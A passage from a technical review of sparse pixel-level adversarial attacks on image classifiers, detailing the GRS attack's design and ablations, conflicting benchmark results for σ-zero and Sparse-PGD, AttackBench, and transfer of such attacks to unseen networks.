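*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) measured the error in predicting the loss from the gradient for such small changes. On CIFAR-10 networks trained against one or two steps of projected gradient descent, the largest error was around 10, but with four or more steps it was around 0.1. The paper argued that a network can't have obfuscated gradients if its loss is nearly linear around the image. However, a loss that is nearly linear over changes of 8/255 may still be far from linear when a pixel changes completely.

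The GRS paper measures the errors directly instead of estimating $\lambda_i$, because the bound's smoothness assumption holds only within regions where no ReLU switches on or off. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump between these regions.

### Predictions compared with true changes

The researchers ran a gradient-guided search on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took 64 images for each network, all of which the search had not yet broken. They tested every possible one-pixel addition, using the colour the gradient favoured, and every possible removal.

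The table shows how well the predictions matched the true changes before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the gradient tends to be misleading. The last two columns compare only the order of the pixels.

| Networks | Effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
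| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four robust | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The nine robust CIFAR-10 networks were adversarially trained against L∞ or L2 perturbations. Even on these networks, the predicted effect of adding a pixel is only weakly related to the true effect. On sAT and sTRADES, all three correlations are negative, so the gradients are misleading. This weakens the paper's claim that the fault lies in the acceptance rule rather than in the gradient, although the acceptance rule may still determine how much misleading gradients harm an attack.

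On the ImageNet networks, however, the gradient is much better at choosing pixels to remove than pixels to add. The error bound doesn't explain this difference, because the same derivation applies to both. One possible reason is that many pixels in the current set have already passed a test of their true effect, while the candidates for addition have not.

The removal ranking's correlation also indicates which kind of attack suits a CIFAR-10 network. It is at least 0.36 on the five of 12 networks where Sparse-PGD is the stronger attack, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS is stronger.

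### From the measurements to five rules

**Accept with the loss.** Since the predicted effects are unreliable everywhere, GRS accepts a proposal only if the true margin falls.

**The gradient's ranking of pixels to add is best followed loosely.** On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that adding one of the 50 or so top-ranked pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but doing so raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, adding a top-ranked pixel did lower the margin, but only by about a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount.

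GRS therefore draws pixels at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average and T is the temperature. A high temperature makes all pixels almost equally likely, while a low one concentrates the draws on the pixels with the highest scores. GRS uses T = 4 for additions.

This limits the damage from a misleading score. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the pixels that would help have an average score of μ, a draw at temperature T finds one at least

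$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{T} - \frac{1}{2T^2}\right)$$

times as often as a uniform draw. With μ = −1, this factor is 0.75 at T = 4 but only 0.22 at T = 1. The guarantee is weaker on the robust ImageNet networks, where a few pixels have extremely high scores. On the three convolutional ones, 18% to 24% of the draws at T = 4 go to the top 1% of pixels, and at T = 2 the attack effectively chooses between about two pixels.

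GRS draws removals at temperature T = 1, which follows their ranking more closely than a higher temperature would. On the four robust ImageNet networks, removing a pixel drawn at T = 1 raised the margin by 35% to 37% less than removing a random one. At T = 4, the difference was only 13% to 14%.

**GRS sets each pixel's colour once, from the gradient's sign.** The signs in the three channels together select one of eight extreme colours. The selected colour was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. Adjusting the colours later did not measurably help, so GRS uses every step to swap pixels.

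The gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a change, so GRS would otherwise keep proposing the same few pixels. To prevent this, it puts every proposed pixel on a "tabu list" and doesn't propose it again until after the next acceptance.

### One iteration of GRS

GRS starts with k random pixels and random values, and stores the margin and gradient of the resulting image. Each iteration has five steps:

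1. Give every unchanged pixel an addition score, which is the sum over channels of the gradient's size times the room to move in the useful direction. Give every changed pixel a removal score based on gradient times current change, the product that Carlini and Wagner used to decide which pixels to freeze.
2. Draw q pixels to add and q to remove, leaving out those on the tabu list.
3. Restore the removed pixels, and set every channel of the added pixels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign.
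4. Run the new image forward and backward through the network.
5. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and its gradient and clear the tabu list. Otherwise, keep the old image and add the proposed pixels to the list.

With a budget of 20 pixels, q starts at 16 and halves until the attack swaps one pixel at a time. If too few pixels are available, GRS clears the tabu list early. It uses the margin gradient when the margin is below 0.5 and the cross-entropy gradient otherwise, but it always uses the margin to decide whether to accept a swap.

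This example uses a greyscale image with k = 3 and q = 1. Pixels A, B and C have already changed, and D to G are candidates. The current margin is 0.40.

| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | Proposed action | Predicted effect on margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, now 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | Restore | +0.40 | 6% |
| B, now 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Restore | +0.10 | 72% |
| C, now 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Restore | +0.25 | 21% |
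| D | 0.9 | −2.0 | Set to 1 | −0.20 | 21% |
| E | 0.3 | −1.0 | Set to 1 | −0.70 | 35% |
| F | 0.5 | 0.8 | Set to 0 | −0.40 | 26% |
| G | 0.5 | 0.2 | Set to 0 | −0.10 | 18% |

D has the largest gradient but can rise by only 0.1, so E gets the highest addition score. Suppose GRS draws B and E. The gradient predicts a margin of −0.20, which would be a success. If the true margin is 0.45, GRS rejects the swap and draws its next proposal from A, C, D, F and G. If it then replaces C with F and the margin falls to 0.31, it keeps that swap, and all the pixels become available again.

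The attack never uses the gradient of a rejected image. The measurements on the robust CIFAR-10 networks imply that only about 2% of single swaps improve the margin before step 1,000 when both temperatures are 4. Skipping the backward pass after a rejection could therefore considerably reduce the computation GRS needs.

### Removing one rule at a time

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for GRS and two variants, each after 10,000 steps. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

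| Network and pixel budget | GRS | No tabu list | Accept every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained, 20 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 20 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained ResNet-50, 50 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer, 50 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 43.7 |

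Across the ten networks in this test, accepting every candidate left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken. No other change had nearly as large an effect. But the result doesn't show how much Sparse-PGD would gain from rejecting bad steps. Sparse-PGD also accepts every candidate, yet its projected version left only 9.4% of images unbroken on the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 26.1% for this variant of GRS. GRS draws its proposals partly at random, so it probably depends more on rejecting bad ones.

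The researchers tested the other choices on an earlier version of GRS, which had no tabu list, used T = 4 for removals and spent a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. On five CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the gradient's colours with random extreme ones raised the share of unbroken images by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Choosing pixels uniformly at random instead of by their scores raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

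The tabu list's four-point benefit on sTRADES seems to come from compensating for the removal ranking, which is misleading on this network. Without the list, GRS left 62.0% of images unbroken with T = 1 for removals and 58.4% with T = 4, so following the ranking closely makes the attack worse. The tabu list prevents the attack from repeating the same bad choices.

### Settings chosen on two networks

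The researchers chose the removal temperature, the tabu list and the decision not to adjust colours by comparing nine variants on 500 ImageNet images and two robust ResNet-50s. On new images, the three settings together improved the attack by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those networks and by 0.9 to 1.6 points on three others, so they seem to carry over to other ImageNet networks, although the 0.9-point gain could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 they made no measurable difference overall. Across 13 combinations of network and budget, GRS and the earlier version each broke 256 images that the other missed.

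The evidence for using the gradient to choose additions on ImageNet is weaker. With the tabu list and T = 1 for removals, drawing additions at T = 4 beat drawing them uniformly by 1.4 points (seven images) on one network and 0.2 points (one image) on the other. Drawing additions at T = 1 left 13.0% and 11.0% of images unbroken, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

### An unexplained advantage on sTRADES

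The measurements give no reason to expect the gradient to help on sTRADES. Both rankings are worse than random there, and the gradient's colour is the best of the eight in only 11% of cases. Before step 1,000, the search accepted gradient-guided proposals only 0.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random ones. The share of images left unbroken was nevertheless 3.4 points lower with GRS than with Sparse-RS. GRS broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed, and Sparse-RS broke only 33 that GRS missed.

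The ablation confirms that the gradient contributes to this advantage, since the earlier version of GRS was weaker on sTRADES when it used uniform choices or random colours. The paper leaves the question open. The measurements cover individual pixels at two moments in the search, on images that had survived until then, whereas GRS swaps up to 16 pixels at once in its early steps. The gradient might be more useful for choosing such groups, or its proposals might be accepted less often but lower the margin more when they are.

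## Changed pixels, success rate and cost compared

Two large tests cover most of the L0 attacks described so far, but their results for σ-zero conflict. In the first, which counts changed features after 1,000 iterations, σ-zero is the strongest attack on nearly every network. In the second, which counts changed pixels after 10,000 iterations, it causes far fewer CIFAR-10 images to be misclassified than GRS or sparse-AutoAttack does.

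### Counting features after 1,000 iterations

Cinà and colleagues attacked 18 networks, four of which appear in the table. Each cell gives the median number of changed features, the success rate at 24 features and the seconds per image. Dashes mark attacks they left out of the ImageNet tests.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer |
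|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 3,072 / 11% / 1.4 | 3,072 / 19% / 11.3 | – | – |
| EAD | 126 / 11% / 2.3 | 90 / 16% / 1.9 | 460 / 35% / 4.13 | 572 / 33% / 11.4 |
| PDPGD | 27 / 42% / 0.6 | 63 / 27% / 0.6 | – | – |
| VFGA | 11 / 77% / 0.2 | 24 / 51% / 0.6 | 14 / 58% / 1.22 | 66 / 40% / 33.9 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 7 / 96% / 0.6 | 26 / 49% / 0.6 | 12 / 63% / 0.73 | 58 / 40% / 4.3 |
| Brendel–Bethge, adversarial start | 7 / 98% / 4.6 | 16 / 66% / 4.7 | 7 / 78% / 231.67 | 31 / 47% / 178.1 |
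| σ-zero | 5 / 99% / 0.7 | 11 / 77% / 0.7 | 5 / 83% / 1.18 | 23 / 51% / 5.7 |

σ-zero had the lowest median on all four networks. Its closest rival was the Brendel–Bethge attack started from a misclassified image, which took about 200 times as long on the ResNet-18. Fast Minimum-Norm was faster than σ-zero but changed about two and a half times as many features on the ImageNet networks. EAD's counts are high because it minimizes a mix of L1 and L2 norms rather than the number of features.

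Apart from VFGA, the attacks differed less in memory use. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, VFGA needed 11.7 GB of graphics memory, while the others needed 1.3 to 1.6 GB.

Medians can hide differences between attacks when a network is inaccurate. On two other robust ImageNet networks, every attack had a median of 0 changed features because the networks misclassified at least half of the images before any attack, but the success rates still differed. On one of these networks, σ-zero succeeded on 85.1% of the images with at most 24 changed features and Fast Minimum-Norm succeeded on 71.0%. Both figures include the images that the network already misclassified.

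σ-zero's lead over Brendel–Bethge also depends on the number of iterations. With only 100, Brendel–Bethge with an adversarial start had a lower median than σ-zero on five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, although it was still several times slower. The shorter run also made Fast Minimum-Norm less reliable. On the ImageNet transformer, its success rate without any limit on changed features fell from 100% to 47.5%, whereas σ-zero still found an adversarial example for every image.

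SparseFool's results are so poor that they are probably not a good measure of the method. On seven of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on only 35% to 71% of the images, even with no limit on the number of changes. On nine of the ten, the median number of changed features was infinite or above 3,000, out of 3,072. One of these networks had no defence, and SparseFool succeeded on 57% of its images, typically by changing the whole image. Modas and colleagues had reported complete success on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with changes to about 1% of the pixels. In Zhong and Liu's test, an ordinary network still classified only 17.5% of images correctly when SparseFool could change up to 20 pixels. The implementation or its settings are therefore the most likely cause of the failures on the undefended network.

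When comparing σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues stopped it as soon as it found a solution within the budget. They write that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, but their detailed results contain more exceptions. At 24 features, a rival attack did better on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, though always by less than one percentage point. σ-zero's leads were much larger, at 8 to 16 points over the better version of Sparse-PGD on six CIFAR-10 networks, and 4 to 13 points on all six ImageNet networks at a budget of 100 features.

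### Counting pixels after 10,000 iterations

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 network and pixel budget, and five ImageNet networks. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for some of these, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Network and pixel budget | GRS | sparse-AutoAttack | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | PGD₀ |
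|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained, 20 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 20 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 26.9 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 48.2 |
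| ImageNet, L∞-trained ResNet-50, 50 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 29.7 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer, 50 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 55.1 |

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight of the 18 settings and significantly weaker in one, the L2-trained network in the table. The differences in the other nine could be due to chance. The ensemble can still break images that GRS misses. On the transformer, GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together left 23.4% of images unbroken, three percentage points fewer than GRS alone.

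σ-zero did much worse on CIFAR-10 than in the feature test. On the nine robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, it left 19% to 37% of images unbroken, while GRS left 3% to 12%. On ImageNet, it was level with GRS on two robust ResNet-50s, and GRS led by 1.5 to 10.8 points on the other three networks.

The ranking of the attacks can also change with the pixel budget. On another robust ImageNet ResNet-50, Sparse-RS led projected Sparse-PGD by 7.4 points at 20 pixels but trailed it by 1.2 points at 100. Zhong and Liu saw a similar change on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and attributed Sparse-RS's advantage at small budgets to the smaller number of possible pixel sets.

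The GRS paper measures compute in units of 10,000 forward passes per image and counts a backward pass as two forward passes. A full run of GRS or of either version of Sparse-PGD takes 3 units, and Sparse-RS takes 1, so sparse-AutoAttack, which combines both Sparse-PGD versions with Sparse-RS, takes up to 7. The ensemble usually needs less because its later attacks skip images that earlier ones have already broken. If a backward pass counted as one forward pass, as Cinà and colleagues count it, GRS would take 2 units and the ensemble up to 5.

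GRS has a larger advantage in running time. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three members of sparse-AutoAttack combined. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the comparison ran every member on every image. Much of the ensemble's time also came from the official Sparse-RS code, which took 277 to 423 seconds although it used the fewest passes.

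Running times from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. Zhong and Liu measured 148 minutes for sparse-AutoAttack on 1,000 images, but they used an older graphics card and attacked sTRADES. The choice of model affects the time because attacks stop early on images where they succeed, and Sparse-PGD runs to the last iteration on most images when it attacks sTRADES.

GRS's advantage on CIFAR-10 does not depend on giving the ensemble more computation. An earlier version of GRS, about as strong as the current one on CIFAR-10, ran for 23,000 steps and used 6.9 units of computation. It was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight of the 13 combinations and significantly weaker on one. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps used slightly less computation than the single long run but broke more images on nine of the 13 combinations, so restarting seems to help more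 than continuing a stalled search.

### Why σ-zero's rank changes

Both papers count images that the network misclassified from the start as broken, so the conflict isn't a matter of how they define success.

Iteration count explains little of σ-zero's lead over Sparse-PGD in the feature test. Cinà and colleagues repeated that test on 16 networks with 5,000 iterations, or 10,000 for Sparse-RS, which needs no backward passes. The table shows success rates at 24 features on the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from their first table.

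| Attack | Original run | Run with five times as many iterations |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 82.9% |

Sparse-PGD remained nine points behind σ-zero. Sparse-RS gained much more and overtook σ-zero on this network, so the longer runs probably help explain why random search looks better in the pixel test.

The choice of networks also affects the results, but it can't fully explain them. The papers appear to share no CIFAR-10 network, but they have three robust ImageNet networks in common. The table compares robust accuracy on these three, using the better version of Sparse-PGD in each test. A budget of 150 features is enough to change all three channels of 50 pixels.

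| Network | 150 features: σ-zero / Sparse-PGD | 50 pixels: σ-zero / Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.9% / 3.0% | 5.5% / 5.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6% / 4.1% | 6.9% / 10.6% |
| Transformer | 12.2% / 21.5% | 37.2% / 30.5% |

σ-zero leads on all three networks when the budget counts features. When it counts pixels, σ-zero still leads on the ResNet-50, is level on the ResNet-18 and trails by almost seven points on the transformer. Since the transformer is the same in both tests, something other than the network must have reversed the order there. The tests used 5,000 and 10,000 iterations and may have used different images, but neither difference seems large enough to produce a swing of 16 points.

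The most plausible explanation is that the two attacks count changes in different units. In the pixel test, σ-zero still minimized the number of changed features, and the researchers then checked whether its result changed at most k pixels. Suppose one adversarial example changes 21 features in 21 different pixels, and another changes 45 features in 15 pixels. The first is better by σ-zero's measure, but it fails a 20-pixel test that the second would pass. Sparse-PGD is at a disadvantage in the feature test because it is designed to select whole pixels and change all their channels.

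Heshmati and colleagues' results with ATOS, which can minimize either changed features or changed pixels, give this some indirect support. The feature version changed about two thirds more pixels than the pixel version on CIFAR-10, but only a third more on an ImageNet ResNet-152, which would fit σ-zero's better results on ImageNet. However, ATOS is a different attack, and this comparison covers only two networks.

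The effect of σ-zero's minimum-norm goal is less clear. Cinà and colleagues ran the attack with and without stopping at the budget, and its success rate at 24 features differed by at most 0.6 points on the six networks in their main comparison. A small difference is expected because σ-zero saves its sparsest solution in either case. A version that searched only within the budget might still succeed on more images, but neither paper tested one.

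σ-zero's default settings suit some L0-trained networks badly, which may also have contributed to the results on sAT and sTRADES. No one has yet compared a pixel version of σ-zero with GRS and Sparse-PGD on the same networks with the same number of passes. Until someone does, the evidence supports σ-zero's lead only for feature counts and GRS's only for pixel budgets.

### AttackBench

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by running every attack under the same conditions. *AttackBench* compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in about 800 configurations, on ordinary and robust networks. It scores each by optimality, or how close the attack comes to the best results of all attacks combined.

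Suppose attack A breaks three images by changing 5, 9 and 40 features, while attack B changes 8, 7 and 30. The best result for each image is 5, 7 and 30, so neither attack is optimal on all three, although each is best on at least one. The benchmark makes this comparison over a range of perturbation budgets rather than at a single value of k, so an attack can't score well just because one budget suits it.

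A high score means an attack comes close to the best known perturbations, which may still be far from the true minimum. The score also depends on the other attacks in the test, so if a new attack finds smaller perturbations, the scores of existing attacks fall even though their results haven't changed.

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero clearly beat every other L0 implementation in this benchmark on nine more robust networks and came very close to the combined best result. Cinà is first author on both papers, so the result is not an independent check. It also doesn't settle the conflict with the pixel test, because GRS appeared later and Sparse-RS uses no gradients.

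The *AttackBench* benchmark appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. It includes a public leaderboard that its developers intend to update as new attacks appear. They conclude that researchers should test new defences against attacks other than their usual ones, because the usual choices can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Transfer to unseen networks

All the scores so far are for attacks that use the target network's own gradients or outputs. Perturbations from sparse gradient attacks rarely fool other networks. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) built perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested them on five other convolutional networks and five transformers. One of the attacks they tested was GreedyFool, which adds influential pixels one at a time and then removes the unnecessary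 ones.

| Attack | Success on the ResNet-50 | Mean on other convolutional networks | Mean on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 99.95% | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| SparseFool | 100% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| GreedyFool | 100% | 15.6% | 5.9% |

These attacks changed 10% to 13% of the pixels, or at least 5,000 per image, but could change each value by at most 10/255. The results therefore don't directly show how well a perturbation that strongly changes 50 pixels would transfer.

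An older test that did not limit how much each pixel could change also found poor transfer. In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) used GreedyFool to attack an Inception v3 network, changing 0.67% of the pixels in the images. The changed images fooled a ResNet-50 only 15.09% of the time. They attribute this to overfitting, because the attack follows one network's gradients for one image.

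Their remedy was to train a generator, a separate network that produces a sparse perturbation for any image in a single pass. It fooled the ResNet-50 on 63.76% of the images while changing 0.46% of the pixels. The approach looked less reliable in later tests by Song and Jung, who point out that such generators control the number of changed pixels only on average. When they required every perturbation to stay within 10% of the pixels, the generator's mean success rate on the ten networks was 6.41%, compared with 12.82% for PGD₀ and 13.60% for unprojected Sparse-PGD. Adjusting the generator's sparsity penalty during training raised its rate to 15.72%.

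Zhong and Liu reported better transfer between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. With 20 pixels, Sparse-PGD's perturbations for VGG11 fooled a ResNet-18 on 40% to 44% of the images, and those for the ResNet-18 fooled VGG11 on 48% to 57%. The unprojected version's perturbations for the ResNet-18 fooled VGG11 on 56.7% of the images, but the ResNet-18 itself on only 52.7%. VGG11 may simply be sensitive to 20 large changes almost anywhere, but the experiment did not test this with random perturbations.

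EAD's high transfer to a distilled MNIST network shows that attacks with an L1 penalty can transfer well, but its adversarial examples were deliberately pushed well past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner argue that white-box access is realistic because an attacker can train a substitute network. These results weaken that argument for attacks that change few pixels, since the real target may still correctly classify an image that fools the substitute.

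### The methods side by side

In the table, "minimum" means that the attack searches for the smallest perturbation, and "fixed" means that it works within a given budget. The unit is what the attack limits or minimizes, which can differ from the unit counted in a test.

| Method | Goal | Unit | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Minimum | Pixels | Many rounds of L2 attacks, up to 16 minutes per image | Can't bring back a pixel it has frozen |
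| EAD | Minimum | L1 and squared L2 norms | Up to 9,000 gradients per image | Small total change, but many changed features |
| SparseFool | Minimum | L1 norm | Repeated DeepFool runs | Plane can be inaccurate far from the boundary point |
| PGD₀ | Fixed | Pixels | A new run for each budget | Set of changed pixels tends to lock |
| Brendel–Bethge, L0 | Minimum | Features | Minutes per ImageNet image | Often fails without a misclassified starting image |
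| Fast Minimum-Norm | Minimum | Features | About 2,000 passes | Many failures in runs of 100 iterations |
| PDPGD | Minimum | Pixels | Up to 100 restarts | Much less sparse than σ-zero in single runs |
| VFGA | Minimum | Features | Over 40 GB of memory on ImageNet | Can't undo a poor early choice |
| L1-APGD | Fixed | L1 norm | A new run for each budget | Can change over a thousand features |
| Sparse-PGD | Fixed | Pixels | 3 units | Accepts harmful steps; weak on sAT and sTRADES |
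| σ-zero | Minimum | Features | About 2,000 passes | Weak on CIFAR-10 when the budget counts pixels |
| ATOS | Minimum | Features, pixels or groups | Repeated runs to find the loss weight | More pixels than its rivals in one transformer test |
| GRS | Fixed | Pixels | 3 units | Weaker than the ensemble on one L2-trained network |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | Fixed | Pixels | Up to 7 units | Misses some images that GRS breaks |
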